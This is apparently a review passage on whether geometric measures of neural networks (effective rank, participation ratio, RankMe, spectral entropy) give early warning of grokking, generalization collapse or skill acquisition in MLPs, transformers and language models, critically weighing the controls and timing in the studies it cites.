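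Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, tracked the entropy of the eigenvalues of the centred activation covariance in a transformer's last hidden layer, divided by its maximum possible value. This ratio fell below 0.609 in all ten random starts, on average 1,020 steps before accuracy on unseen pairs reached 99%. (In a layer of 128 units, 0.609 would correspond to about 19 effective dimensions.) But accuracy may have been rising for some time before it reached 99%. The entropy also fell in MLPs that never generalized.

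The critical value also does not carry over between tasks. It was 0.655 for combining permutations of five objects, so a researcher would have to watch a network grok before knowing what value to look for. Truong and colleagues also used the entropy to forecast the remaining training time, on average 12,370 steps ahead, with a 95% prediction interval of plus or minus 6,000 steps.

One measure of weight updates does much better at separating runs that grokked from controls. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) tracks the gap between the second and third singular values of a matrix that summarizes those updates. The gap shrank 15- to 110-fold in all 12 runs that grokked, and by a comparable amount in only 1 of the 24 that didn't. But 18 of those 24 controls had no weight decay. The other six are a fairer comparison, because they had the same weight decay as the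 runs that grokked but trained on an operation the network failed to learn. The one false positive was among these six.

This is good evidence that the gap can confirm grokking. It is weaker evidence that the gap can warn of grokking in advance, because the reported decline is measured from early training to after the network had generalized. A difference between two singular values also shrinks when all the updates shrink by the same factor, unless the researcher normalizes them first. The participation ratio (PR) of the same values would not change.

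Networks do seem to make hidden progress before they start to generalize. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) separated each network into its final layer, the readout, and everything before it. They measured how many random dimensions they needed to keep for the classes to remain linearly separable at least half the time. Fewer dimensions mean better-separated classes. On modular addition, permutations and a parity task, the representation improved gradually before test accuracy rose, while the readout fitted the training examples. Because the PR ignores the class labels, which their measure uses, it could miss such an improvement altogether.

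### When the rank falls

The evidence for rank as a signal is stronger, at least in transformers. All 29 of Mehendale and Chopra's successful transformers had memorized their training pairs by step 250, but they began to generalize at different times, from step 6,500 to step 21,000. This spread makes it possible to distinguish changes that follow memorization from those that accompany generalization.

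They followed the effective rank, computed from singular values, of the weights that feed the transformer's feed-forward block. It fell twice. The first fall came from weight decay, not grokking. Weight decay multiplied the weights by 0.999 at every step, so by step 4,000 the contribution of the random starting values had shrunk to 2% of its original size. Random weights spread over all directions, and losing them lowered the effective rank to about 60% of its initial value. Anyone who compared the start of training with a checkpoint shortly before the onset of grokking might mistake this large fall for a warning that grokking was about to begin.

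The second fall followed the onset closely. On average, it was steepest 905 steps after the onset, with a standard deviation of 506, and the correlation between the two times was 0.99. Between step 4,000 and the end of training, the effective rank fell by 60% in the transformers that generalized and by 15% to 23% in the seven that never did.

Only one of those seven controls had the same weight decay as the successful runs, and its effective rank fell by 15%. In the other six, weaker decay had not yet removed the random starting values by step 4,000, so part of the fall in their effective rank is left over from the first stage. One matched control is little evidence, but the successful runs can also serve as controls for one another until they generalize. The table shows how many directions hold 99% of the sum of squared singular values, with the number of runs in brackets.

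| Training step | Before own onset | After own onset | Never generalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 77 (17) | 43 (12) | 84 (1) |
| 12,500 | 72 (9) | 32 (20) | 86 (1) |
| 15,000 | 67 (8) | 22 (21) | 81 (1) |

At the same training step and with the same weight decay, networks that had generalized used far fewer directions than networks that had not. Rank is therefore a good way to confirm that this transformer has generalized and to estimate when the change happened.

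The second fall does not give early warning of the onset. It began 1,888 steps before the onset on average, but by then test accuracy averaged 34% and had already passed 10% in 28 of the 29 runs. This lead comes from setting the onset at 95% accuracy. With a threshold of 10%, the fall would nearly always have started after the onset.

Low rank in some matrices is not a sign of generalization. The transformer's query matrix had rank 4 in every run, including all seven failed runs. The model has four attention heads, and its answer depends only on where each head attends from the final position, which always holds the equals sign. Each head therefore needs only one query direction.

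### A reorganization that the rank missed

In the MLP, where the IPR gave false alarms, the effective rank missed the event. Between the start of training and the onset, the neurons became periodic and test accuracy rose to 95%, but the effective rank of the first-layer weights only increased from 114.6 to about 116, out of a possible 128.

The transformer's embedding becomes low-rank because it concentrates on about four frequencies. Each frequency needs two directions, a cosine and a sine, so about eight directions are enough. The MLP spreads its weights over roughly 45 of the 48 available frequencies, so there is no reason to expect it to become low-rank.

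The MLP's effective rank eventually fell by about 10%, but the fall started 6,367 steps after the onset. It also came after the onset in all 45 MLP runs on three tasks. Mehendale and Chopra traced the fall to the optimizer, AdamW, which divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus a small constant. Late in training, the gradients were so small that the constant dominated, and AdamW behaved like ordinary gradient descent with a very high learning rate. They continued three runs from step 20,000, when test accuracy was already 100%. The effective rank fell from 115.1 to 104.8 with the usual constant of 10⁻⁸, but rose to 117.8 with 10⁻⁶. The late fall therefore reflected a real change in the weights, but that change depended on the size of the constant.

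A second way of counting directions seemed to show that the MLP did become simpler. It counts how many of a weight matrix's strongest singular directions must be kept for the network to retain 99% of its test accuracy. This number fell by almost half right after the onset. Mehendale and Chopra then counted how many directions must be kept for the network's outputs to stay within 10% of their original values.

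| Step | Directions to keep accuracy | Directions to keep outputs | Median margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,000 | 119 | 122 | 0.025 |
| 20,000 | 65 | 122 | 0.470 |
| 100,000 | 89 | 127 | 0.611 |

The margin, the gap between the correct output and the largest wrong one, explains the disagreement. Accuracy depends only on which output is largest. If the correct output is 1.0 and the runner-up is 0.9, removing a direction that shifts one of them by 0.2 can change the answer. If the runner-up is 0.5, the same shift can't change the answer. As the margin grew, more directions could be removed without changing the predictions, although the outputs still depended on as many directions as before.

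The training loss explains this. The MLP learned to output 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the other 96, a target that contains all 97 Fourier components in equal amounts. One frequency accounts for two of these components, so leaving it out changes the outputs by √(2/97), or about 14%, which is more than the 10% allowed.

In the transformer, both counts confirm the narrowing. Three thousand steps before the onset, each weight matrix needed between 27 and 53 directions to keep the outputs within 10%. At the onset it needed 11 to 17, and eventually 8 to 13. For three of the four matrices, half of the narrowing had happened by 740 to 960 steps before the onset, when test accuracy was about 60%. The narrowing coincided with the cleanup that Nanda and colleagues described, when the network loses what it had memorized. Transformers that never generalized needed two to nine times as many directions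 at the end of training.

### Reading the rank at the onset

*At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) shows that measuring networks at onset, when they start to generalize, gives the wrong number for comparing trained networks. Truong trained MLPs on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for 200,000 steps, far beyond the onset, which this study sets at 90% test accuracy. Truong measured the exponential entropy of the squared singular values of the embedding.

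In one series, Truong fixed the overall size of the weights at various levels. The rank at the onset was typically 3 to 5 times its settled value. For the networks that generalized fastest, the paper gives about 50 at the onset and about 7 later, a factor of 7. The rank at the onset can be misleading, however. Two neighbouring settings had ranks of 46 and 48 at the onset, but after long training the first was still at 42 and the second had fallen to 12. The first had not fully generalized, and its accuracy stayed near 99%.

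The error occurs with several measures. In networks trained with ordinary weight decay, the embedding's PR at the onset was 2.2 times its settled value, its exponential entropy was 2.5 to 2.6 times, and its stable rank was 1.4 to 1.7 times. The overstatement was smaller in a transformer, at about 1.3 to 1.5 times. The transformer result comes from fewer runs, because only 16 of the 21 transformers with weights of fixed size reached 90% accuracy.

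Truong also found that compression finished at least 10,000 steps after the onset, and uses this to dispute an earlier claim. In 2024, Yunis and colleagues reported that the validation loss drops at the same time as all the weight matrices become low-rank. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes this result for both modular arithmetic and image classification, and adds that neither change happened without enough weight decay.

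Much of this disagreement comes from dating different things.

| Study and network | Event | Average or median time from onset (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Mehendale and Chopra, transformer | Fall begins | 1,888 before |
| Mehendale and Chopra, transformer | Fall is steepest | 905 after |
| Mehendale and Chopra, MLP | Fall begins | 6,367 after |
| Truong, MLP | Fall is 90% complete | 17,000 to 18,000 after |
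| Truong, transformer | Fall is 90% complete | about 27,000 after |

In a transformer, the fall in dimensionality can overlap with the rise in accuracy and still take a long time to finish. Changes 900 steps apart would look simultaneous on a plot of the full training run, so both descriptions can be right for transformers, but "coincide" is wrong for Mehendale and Chopra's MLP.

The order can also change with the task. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) studied bracket matching (Dyck) and turning commands into actions (SCAN). On these tasks, the leading singular value of the query matrix separated from the rest mostly after grokking. The paper therefore treats the separation on these tasks as a consequence of grokking, whereas its expected order for modular arithmetic was separation first, then grokking.

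Truong then looked for what controls the delay. One candidate was layer normalization (LayerNorm), which standardizes each token's activations. In a transformer without LayerNorm, 87% of the total fall in embedding rank had happened by the onset of generalization. Adding LayerNorm and changing nothing else reduced this to 25%. The experiment used few random starts and stopped at 60,000 steps, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

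Truong counts the fall from the start of training. Mehendale and Chopra find that a similar share, 78%, of the fall in their embedding comes before the onset when they count this way. But for the feed-forward input weights, the share drops from about 69% to 37% once they leave out the early decay of the random starting values. Some of Truong's 87% probably comes from the same kind of decay. If so, LayerNorm could lower the share just by letting the network generalize before its starting values have disappeared, and the share alone can't distinguish this from a delay in compression.

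Truong tested the hypothesis that LayerNorm, by making a network insensitive to the scale of its activations, lets it generalize while its embedding still has a high rank. Truong fixed the criteria in advance and then trained a transformer that only rescaled its embedding vectors. The share stayed at 90%, so the hypothesis failed.

In some of the MLPs, the rank levelled off at about 22 after the onset, then fell much later to about 4 as the overall size of the weights doubled. Truong therefore checks that the rank has stopped changing before treating it as the value for the trained network. The late fall resembles the one that Mehendale and Chopra traced to AdamW's constant and may have the same cause.

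### Imposing low rank

If low rank caused grokking, giving a network low rank from the beginning should make it generalize sooner. To test this, Mehendale and Chopra wrote a weight matrix as a product W = AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows, so the rank of W cannot exceed r. Factoring a matrix also changes how it trains, so the proper control is a factored matrix with r large enough to impose no limit. In the transformer, the control has r = 128.

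| Matrix | r | Runs that generalized | Mean onset of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward input | 128 | 5 of 5 | 14,100 |
| | 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 |
| | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| | 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 |
| | 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 |
| Embedding | 128 | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| | 32 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| | 16 | 0 of 5 | none |
| | 8 | 0 of 5 | none |

The finished solution needs only about 13 directions of the feed-forward input and 8 of the embedding. Most of these limits allow that many, but the limits still did not help. Some averages are lower than the control's, but they exclude runs that failed to generalize within 25,000 steps. With five runs per setting and wide variation between them, the experiment could miss a small benefit but not a large one.

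Splitting the MLP's weight matrix made grokking start sooner, but limiting the rank of the split matrix delayed it. An ordinary MLP reached its onset at about step 12,480, one with a split matrix and no effective rank limit at step 1,667, and one with a rank limit of 32 at about step 4,130. Without the unlimited split matrix as a control, low rank would appear to make grokking three times as fast. Mehendale and Chopra also tried a penalty on the sum of the singular values. It lowered the effective rank to 78.5 well before the onset and delayed the onset from step 12,700 to step 16,200.

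These results are evidence that low rank alone is not enough to cause grokking. Compression could still play a role later in training, because a network might need many directions while it searches for the solution and few once it has found it. For this reason, *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) proposes a penalty that shrinks weak directions but lets the network regrow any that the task needs. Truong and colleagues cite work by DeMoss and colleagues in which a penalty on the entropy of the weights' singular values induced grokking.

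Truong and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment. They mixed representations during training to keep the entropy from falling, and generalization began 5,020 steps later (p = 0.044). When they also kept the size of the weights on its normal course, the delay was 8,304 steps. This suggests that the network has to concentrate its activity to generalize. But mixing representations also damages the information in them, which could delay learning by itself, and Truong and colleagues don't claim to have fully established a cause.

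### A brief peak in the Gini index

Some signals appear only around the transition. Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, found that the Gini index of the absolute values of all the weights rose by about 25% for some 50 epochs (passes through the training data) and then returned to its earlier level. Across 1,000 random starts, the index peaked within 10 epochs of the jump in accuracy.

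The peak dates the jump impressively well, but the jump was not grokking in the usual sense. The task was XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. It has only four input patterns, and Wang used the same four for training and testing. The peak therefore marks when a network suddenly fits its data, and a network that only memorizes might also produce a peak.

Wang's main measure is called "effective dimensionality" but is unrelated to the participation ratio. Wang places the gradients on a graph, where any gradient above a threshold passes part of its value to its neighbours, which can set off a cascade. The "dimensionality" D is the exponent that relates the size of the largest cascade to the number of weights. On XOR, D rose from 0.90 before the transition to 1.20 after it.

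*Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (Wang, 2026), a companion paper, tested D on modular addition, with separate test data and with runs that never generalized. D began to differ between successful and failed runs 100 to 200 epochs before accuracy changed, which is the kind of evidence needed to show that D can give early warning. In the failed runs, D stayed above 1 and never entered the later regime, which implies that it ended below 1 in the successful runs. On XOR, D moved in the opposite direction, so a value of D means little without a reference run on the same task.

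### When generalization collapses

A network can also lose its ability to generalize while its training accuracy stays perfect. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) trained an MLP without weight decay on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for ten million steps, far longer than usual. Test accuracy peaked at around one million steps and then fell to about 50%. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) reported a collapse in a transformer that had learned modular addition. They call this anti-grokking.

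Four measures that had followed the MLP through memorization and grokking failed to identify the collapse:

- The overall size of the weights kept growing, as it had before.
- Activation sparsity, the fraction of units below a threshold, also kept rising. It had a similar value at peak accuracy and deep in the collapse.
- Absolute weight entropy fell sharply, although earlier work had proposed a sharp fall as a sign of generalization.
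- An estimate of how much the outputs change when 10% of the weights become zero stayed low.

Two other measures did change. One is the exponent α of the power law that describes the largest eigenvalues of each layer's weights, where a lower α means that a few eigenvalues are far larger than the rest. In the MLP, the average α fell from 4.0 before grokking to 2.9 at peak accuracy and 1.1 in the collapse. In the modular addition transformer, the average rose during the collapse, so the direction of change again depends on the network.

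Correlation traps, as Prakash and Martin call them, were a clearer signal. To find them, they shuffle all the entries of a weight matrix, which should leave its eigenvalues within a range predicted by random matrix theory, and count any that lie far above it. The MLP had no traps at peak accuracy. During the collapse, it had an average of 7.5 in the first layer and one in the second. With weight decay, it also developed traps (two in the first layer and one in the second) but lost only a little accuracy, so traps are a better sign of the late phase than of how much accuracy the network has lost.

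A weakness of the digit experiment as an example of grokking is that it starts from weights eight times their normal size, following a well-known earlier demonstration. Chou and colleagues concluded that the delayed generalization in that demonstration is an artefact of the training recipe, which makes the representation worse early on and leaves the readout misaligned. The collapse on modular addition does not depend on this recipe.

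Prakash and Martin did not include the PR, the IPR or the effective rank in their comparison, but their account of the traps suggests that the PR of the weights would fall. They attribute the traps to a large shift in the average of a matrix's entries. For a 200 × 200 matrix of random weights with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the PR of the squared singular values is about 100. Adding 0.5 to every entry creates one dominant direction and lowers the PR to about 20. From that drop alone, a researcher could not tell whether a network had lost its ability to generalize or a transformer had just acquired it.

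## Tests on transformers and language models during training

A language model learns many skills at different times, so it has no single moment at which it starts to generalize. Its training loss is an average over every token it predicts, so a large improvement on one kind of text may hardly change the loss. An internal measure could therefore be more useful for language models than for networks trained on modular addition, but it is also harder to test, because no theory predicts what the finished network should look like inside.

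### Three phases while the loss falls

Such tests are possible on OLMo 2, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, and Pythia, a family from the research group EleutherAI, because their developers published checkpoints from throughout training. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) ran 15,000 web texts through these checkpoints and recorded the last layer's activations at each text's final token. They computed RankMe from covariance eigenvalues instead of singular values.

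While the loss fell almost steadily, RankMe dropped quickly as the learning rate was still ramping up, rose to two or three times its low point, and then fell again. Li and colleagues call these phases warmup, entropy-seeking and compression-seeking. They found them in OLMo 2 and in Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, in intermediate layers as well as the last. Massive activations are an unlikely cause, because they mostly occur at first tokens and delimiters. There may be more than three phases, since the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 showed signs of further rises and falls late in training.

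To find out what the models learned in each phase, Li and colleagues compared Pythia with a simple lookup method. For any prompt, the method finds the longest ending that also occurs in the training data and counts which tokens followed it there. For 89% of the general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, that ending was at most five tokens long. The correlation between Pythia's probabilities and the lookup method's rose during the expansion phase, peaked near its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose suddenly at about the time of the peak, so most of the improvement came during the compression phase. Accuracy on multiple-choice science questions from SciQ improved throughout both phases.

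Li and colleagues conclude that models memorize short phrases during the expansion and learn to use longer contexts during the compression. The timing is consistent with this, but a rise in TriviaQA accuracy is weak evidence of a shift away from memorization, because trivia questions also test memory for facts.

They also built a model simple enough to analyse, in which one linear layer turns each input into a short vector and another turns the vector into a score for each class. When trained with cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, this model goes through all three phases if some classes are much more common than others and the vector has fewer entries than there are classes. Language models meet both conditions. The simple model separates the common classes first, and its vectors spread out. By the time it learns the rare classes, it has no unused directions left and must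 reuse some. Gradient descent changes each singular value at a rate proportional to its current size, so the strongest direction takes up most of the new information and RankMe falls. The compression phase disappears if the classes are equally common or the vector has enough dimensions for all of them.

These controls make the mechanism credible, but they weaken the link between compression and long contexts, because the simple model compresses without any text or context. A language model might therefore compress because of how often words occur, and just happen to get better at trivia at the same time.

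Li and colleagues also removed the ten strongest directions from the representations of the larger OLMo 2, and the model's accuracy on SciQ barely changed, falling from 97.0% to 96.6%. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 15.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The participation ratio (PR) mostly reflects the strongest directions, so on this task it could largely measure directions that the model can do without.

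### Opposite movements in post-training

Post-training hardly alters the relative sizes of the singular values in a model's weights, as Qi and colleagues found, but it does change the RankMe of activations. Li and colleagues followed Tülu 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, through three stages:

- Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, raised RankMe.
- Direct preference optimization, which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, also raised RankMe.
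- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check, lowered it.

The fall in RankMe coincided with a loss of variety. On problems from a mathematics competition, the model after 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning did better than its predecessor with 16 attempts per problem but worse with 256. It became more reliable on some problems but stopped solving others that it had occasionally solved before. Counting solutions over many attempts measures this loss directly, and Li and colleagues do not show that RankMe detected it earlier.

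Li and colleagues also fine-tuned successive checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on a set of chat data. Later checkpoints had a higher RankMe and fitted that data better, but did not improve in the same way on a different set of chats. Pretraining time and RankMe increased together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. They describe their findings as primarily correlational.

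### A collapse before every hard task

Li and colleagues did not test whether RankMe changes before a model acquires a skill. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, did, by training transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters. Each learned eight tasks at once, including copying, sorting, addition and multiplication, at three levels of difficulty. A task counted as learned once accuracy reached 50% and stayed there for three checkpoints in a row. Billa computed a separate RankMe for each task from the final layer's activations on 200 examples. (So few examples can lower high values of RankMe, but they cannot explain a collapse followed by a recovery.)

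For every task and model size, RankMe fell sharply between steps 200 and 1,000 and then recovered. Billa classed addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication as hard. At the middle difficulty level, the models learned these tasks between steps 2,600 and 6,900. RankMe reached its low point before the model learned the task in all 54 combinations of hard task, model size and random start, which Billa calls a precursor rate of 100%. The models learned most of the easy tasks while RankMe was falling, so the low point did not clearly come before learning on those tasks.

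The perfect score is almost entirely a result of timing. Every task's RankMe collapses within the first 1,000 steps, so the collapse must come before the model learns any task after that point. Using step 1,000 as the predictor for every task would also have scored 100% on the same hard tasks in the main runs. At the easiest level, the models learned some "hard" tasks early too, and across all three levels the rate was 89% in the models with 25 and 85 million parameters. The exception was probably single-digit multiplication, which these models learned at steps 900 and 500.

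As with grokking, the best check is a run in which the event never happens. Of Billa's 144 combinations of task, level and model, 142 succeeded. One of the other two doesn't count as a failure because Billa stopped the largest model's training early. The other is two-digit multiplication in the smallest model, which never reached 50% accuracy. RankMe for multiplication collapsed in that model as it did in the others, but Billa left this case out of the precursor count because the model never learned the task.

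For a second check, on Pythia, Billa screened seven more benchmarks for a skill that the 2.8-billion-parameter model learns late, and chose a logical deduction task that requires putting things in order. RankMe on the task's prompts reached a low of 7.8 at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000. Accuracy was 0% up to step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000. The reported gap of about 49,000 steps runs from the recovery at step 1,000 to step 50,000, when accuracy was still only 24%. Measured to 50% accuracy, as for the small models, the gap would be about 142,000 steps.

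Pythia-410M went through the same collapse and recovery on the same task, with RankMe reaching a low of 6.8 at step 32. The model's accuracy peaked at 28% around step 100,000 and then dropped to 4%. RankMe therefore followed the same pattern in a model that kept improving and in one that later got worse. On seven easier benchmarks, RankMe also reached its low between steps 32 and 256. The collapse seems to be a general feature of early training, and is probably the warmup phase that Li and colleagues describe.

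Among the hard tasks, a deeper collapse, meaning a lower RankMe, did not predict earlier learning either. For modular arithmetic, RankMe fell to about 2.0 in models of every size, and Billa suggests that this reflects the circle on which a network can arrange remainders. But the models could not yet do modular arithmetic at that point, except perhaps at the easiest level, so a RankMe near 2 could instead mean that they were treating nearly all the inputs alike.

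Billa came closest to a causal test by freezing one layer of the smallest model for the first 1,000 steps. Freezing the output layer delayed three-digit addition by 14,000 steps, but the model then learned two-digit multiplication, which it otherwise never mastered. The effects varied with the random start, and Billa does not treat them as reliable evidence of causation.

### Rank as a record of training settings

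A measure that gives no warning could still be useful for judging a finished model. To test this, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small language models for *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*. The models had between 4 and 75 million parameters, excluding embeddings, and differed in batch size, weight decay, learning rate and amount of training text. The study focuses on the unembedding matrix, which turns a model's final vector into a score for each of 50,304 tokens, and reports the matrix's effective rank as a percentage of the maximum.

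Larger batches consistently gave a higher effective rank, but the loss was lowest at intermediate batch sizes. The proposed explanation is that common tokens dominate the updates from small batches and push many rows of the matrix in similar directions. Larger batches average out this effect, but very large ones can slow learning.

Stronger weight decay also raised the effective rank, the opposite of its effect in the grokking transformers. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that here it kept a few directions from dominating. The smallest models nevertheless reached their lowest loss with the weakest weight decay, and therefore with a low rank.

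Models with similar losses could have very different effective ranks. Effective rank ranged from 40% to 80% among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, and from 10% to 80% among the smallest models with a loss around 6.5. Across all 108 models, a higher effective rank went with a lower loss, with a rank correlation of −0.70. Adjusting for every training setting weakened the correlation to −0.13 (or −0.26, according to a second table in the paper). Adding effective rank to a prediction based on model size, compute and amount of text did not improve it.

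Controlling for batch size could hide a real effect. If larger batches improved the loss by raising the rank, the adjustment would remove that benefit. The stronger argument against using rank to choose a model is that many low-rank models had good losses and many high-rank models had poor ones. Kulkarni and colleagues also tried the average similarity between token vectors and two measures of how evenly the vectors spread, but none of these reliably predicted performance.

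The study also revisits Pythia-14M, where low rank looked harmful because the model's effective rank drops sharply late in training as it gets worse at predicting text. Kulkarni and colleagues trained an OLMo-style model that differed only in the arrangement of its attention layers, and it showed neither change. Another run, with less text and smaller batches, ended with a low rank but no rise in loss, so low rank is not sufficient to cause the decline. It could still be necessary, because the one model that declined also had a low rank.

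### Why the sign changes

Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, found strong correlations between the PR of activations and accuracy. Across 52 image classifiers, a higher PR in the output went with higher accuracy, but across eight text models fine-tuned to tell positive from negative film reviews, it went with lower accuracy (correlation −0.96).

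| Networks compared | Measured on | Higher dimension goes with |
|---|---|---|
| 52 image classifiers | output activations | higher accuracy |
| 8 sentiment classifiers | output activations | lower accuracy |
| 3 image classifiers with added noise | activations before the final layer | lower accuracy |
| 108 language models | unembedding weights | lower loss |
| The same 108 models | final-layer activations | higher loss |

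The number of classes can explain why images and reviews gave opposite results. Suppose a classifier gathers all the examples of each class at one point and places the points at equal distances from one another. If the C classes are equally common, the variance is spread equally over C − 1 directions, so the PR is C − 1. That is 1 for two classes and 999 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. A well-trained sentiment classifier should therefore have a PR near 1, and the most accurate of the eight had a PR of 1.27, compared with 4.43 for the least accurate. An ImageNet classifier needs many more directions to keep its classes apart.

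Yadav's experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, fit this account. A network called ResNet18 had a PR of 9.8 just before its final layer, close to the expected 9. Keeping only the nine strongest directions cost 0.05 percentage points of accuracy, but keeping eight cost 3 points. (The match isn't general, since another ResNet18 in the same paper was more accurate and had an output PR of only 4.1.)

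Noise can also produce high dimensionality. When Yadav added random noise to ResNet18's activations, the PR rose from 9.8 to 229 and accuracy fell by 1.5 points. Yadav treats this as evidence that the change in geometry lowered accuracy. But noise also damages the information the classifier needs, so accuracy would fall even if the PR had no effect on it.

The opposite signs for the 108 language models have a different explanation. The rank correlation between effective rank and loss was −0.70 for the unembedding weights and 0.77 for the final layer's activations. Adjusting linearly for model size and amount of training text reduced the correlation for activations to −0.01, so the apparent harm from high-dimensional activations came mostly from comparing models of different sizes. The unembedding matrix and the activations are also separate objects, and Kulkarni and colleagues warn against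 substituting one for the other.

Across 15 generative language models, Yadav found a correlation of 0.69 between the output PR and the logarithm of the ratio of output PR to input PR. This does not settle the question, because the output PR appears in both quantities, making some correlation likely whatever the models do, and because Yadav did not measure the models' accuracy.

### Failed runs that look easy to read

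Comparing repeated runs of a single model avoids differences in size and task. *Through the Looking Glass* gives results for eight runs of a small language model that differed only in random starting weights and data order. Five reached a perplexity of 19.0 to 19.7, and their early layers had PRs of 98 to 107. The three failed runs had perplexities of 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5 and PRs of 46, 41 and 30.

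The failed runs seemed easier to interpret. On the paper's test of how well a unit's weights identify the inputs that activate it most, the failed models scored 41 to 49 and the successful ones 34 to 38. This may be because a network with less variety in its representations gives each unit fewer distinct inputs to respond to. Ranking models by this test alone would favor the failed ones, so the paper always reports its readability score together with the PR.

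This is a sensible use of the PR, but it did not reveal a hidden failure, because perplexity had already separated the two groups. The author used perplexity to exclude the failed runs before computing any readability score. The figures come from finished models, so they cannot show whether the PR diverged before the loss did.

Gowda and Mittal (2026), in *Representations Have Trajectories*, tracked rank over time in 4,084 small networks that learned to reproduce a matrix. They classified each run as low or high rank by the lowest stable rank in any layer, with 1.5 as the boundary. Runs that stayed collapsed to effectively one dimension throughout form a separate group.

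| Course of the rank | Share of runs | Runs that reached a very low loss |
|---|---|---|
| High throughout | 43% | 35% |
| Collapse, then recovery | 5% | 83% |
| Low throughout | 26% | 41% |
| One dimension throughout | 27% | 0.9% |

In these networks, runs that recovered after a collapse were more likely to succeed, but such recoveries were rare, and most successful runs did not follow this pattern. The categories also depend on the final rank, so they cannot be used to forecast success. The training setup alone, including the optimizer and depth, predicted success with an AUC of 0.946, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the category raised the AUC only to 0.966.

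Gowda and Mittal also forecast outcomes using only the first quarter of training. Of the networks that had begun to recover by then, 36% eventually succeeded, compared with 5% of those still stuck at a low rank. They did not adjust this comparison for the setup, nor did they include training loss at the same point among the predictors they compared. When they repeated the experiment with three random starts, half of the networks started from weight matrices of rank one. All 2,846 networks in the one-dimensional group were already nearly one-dimensional after a single training step, so their low rank reflected a bad starting point rather than a hidden change.

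A high rank could also accompany failure. Among 192 image networks without skip connections, all 18 that kept a high stable rank failed because their gradients had vanished and their weights were not changing. Another network reached 90% accuracy with a stable rank near 1.05. Its effective rank never fell below 10, so the weaker directions still carried useful information. Gowda and Mittal extended the work to vision transformers but not to language models.

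### Loss on the right task

Billa's data allow a direct comparison between RankMe and the loss on a single task. At each checkpoint, Billa recorded the log-probability that the model gave to the correct answer, which is the task loss with the sign reversed. The table shows how often RankMe reached its minimum before this log-probability had completed a given fraction of its total rise. The last column gives the result for accuracy. The table includes all the hard tasks at every level that the models learned.

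| Model size | A quarter of the rise | Half | Three quarters | 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405,000 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.8 million | 0% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| 7.4 million | 0% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| 25 million | 0% | 33% | 89% | 89% |
| 85 million | 0% | 22% | 78% | 89% |

At least a quarter of the improvement in the task's loss always came before RankMe reached its lowest point, and in the three larger models at least half usually did. Billa objects that accuracy was still at most 15% by then, so the models could not do the task, which is a fair reason not to say they had learned it. But the early improvement may come from learning the form of an answer, for example that digits follow the equals sign, and the collapse in RankMe may reflect the same thing. Comparing the correct answer with wrong answers of the same form would separate learning the skill from learning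 the format.

Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, give a more specific signal. Billa trained them on the final layer to predict each character of the answer. Just before the smallest model learned to copy five digits, it got no whole strings right, while the probe got 81% of the characters right. If the probe's errors were independent, it would get about 35% of whole strings right. The activations therefore held information that the model was not yet using. The task was easy, and the model learned it during the collapse.

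Other gaps between probe and model are less convincing, because Billa scored the probe by character and the model by whole answer. In multiplication, the 85-million-parameter model got 47% of answers right just before the task counted as learned, and the probe got 77% of characters right. For a three-digit answer, getting each digit right 77% of the time would give 46% of whole answers right, no better than the model. In the parity task, the answer is ODD or EVEN. A probe that guessed the first letter and got the rest right would score 86% by letter, and Billa's probe scored 87% in the smallest model.

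The probes also took about 146 of the project's 231 hours of computing, while RankMe took about a second per checkpoint in the smallest model. RankMe has less of a practical advantage over the log-probability, because computing RankMe for a task requires inputs from that task, and a researcher who has the inputs usually has the answers too. A measure that needs no answers would be most useful for detecting changes that nobody thought to test for. Li and colleagues' version, computed on general web text, could in principle detect such changes, but they needed separate tests of memory and knowledge to interpret its turning points.

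Fine-tuning can change a model in ways that the training loss does not show. Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, retrained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to forecast series of numbers. They computed the effective rank from covariance eigenvalues and left out the first token to avoid attention sinks. As the forecasts improved, the average effective rank on ordinary text fell from about 165 to 25. The model was forgetting language. Its perplexity on text rose over the same period, so testing it on text would have revealed the problem without measuring rank.

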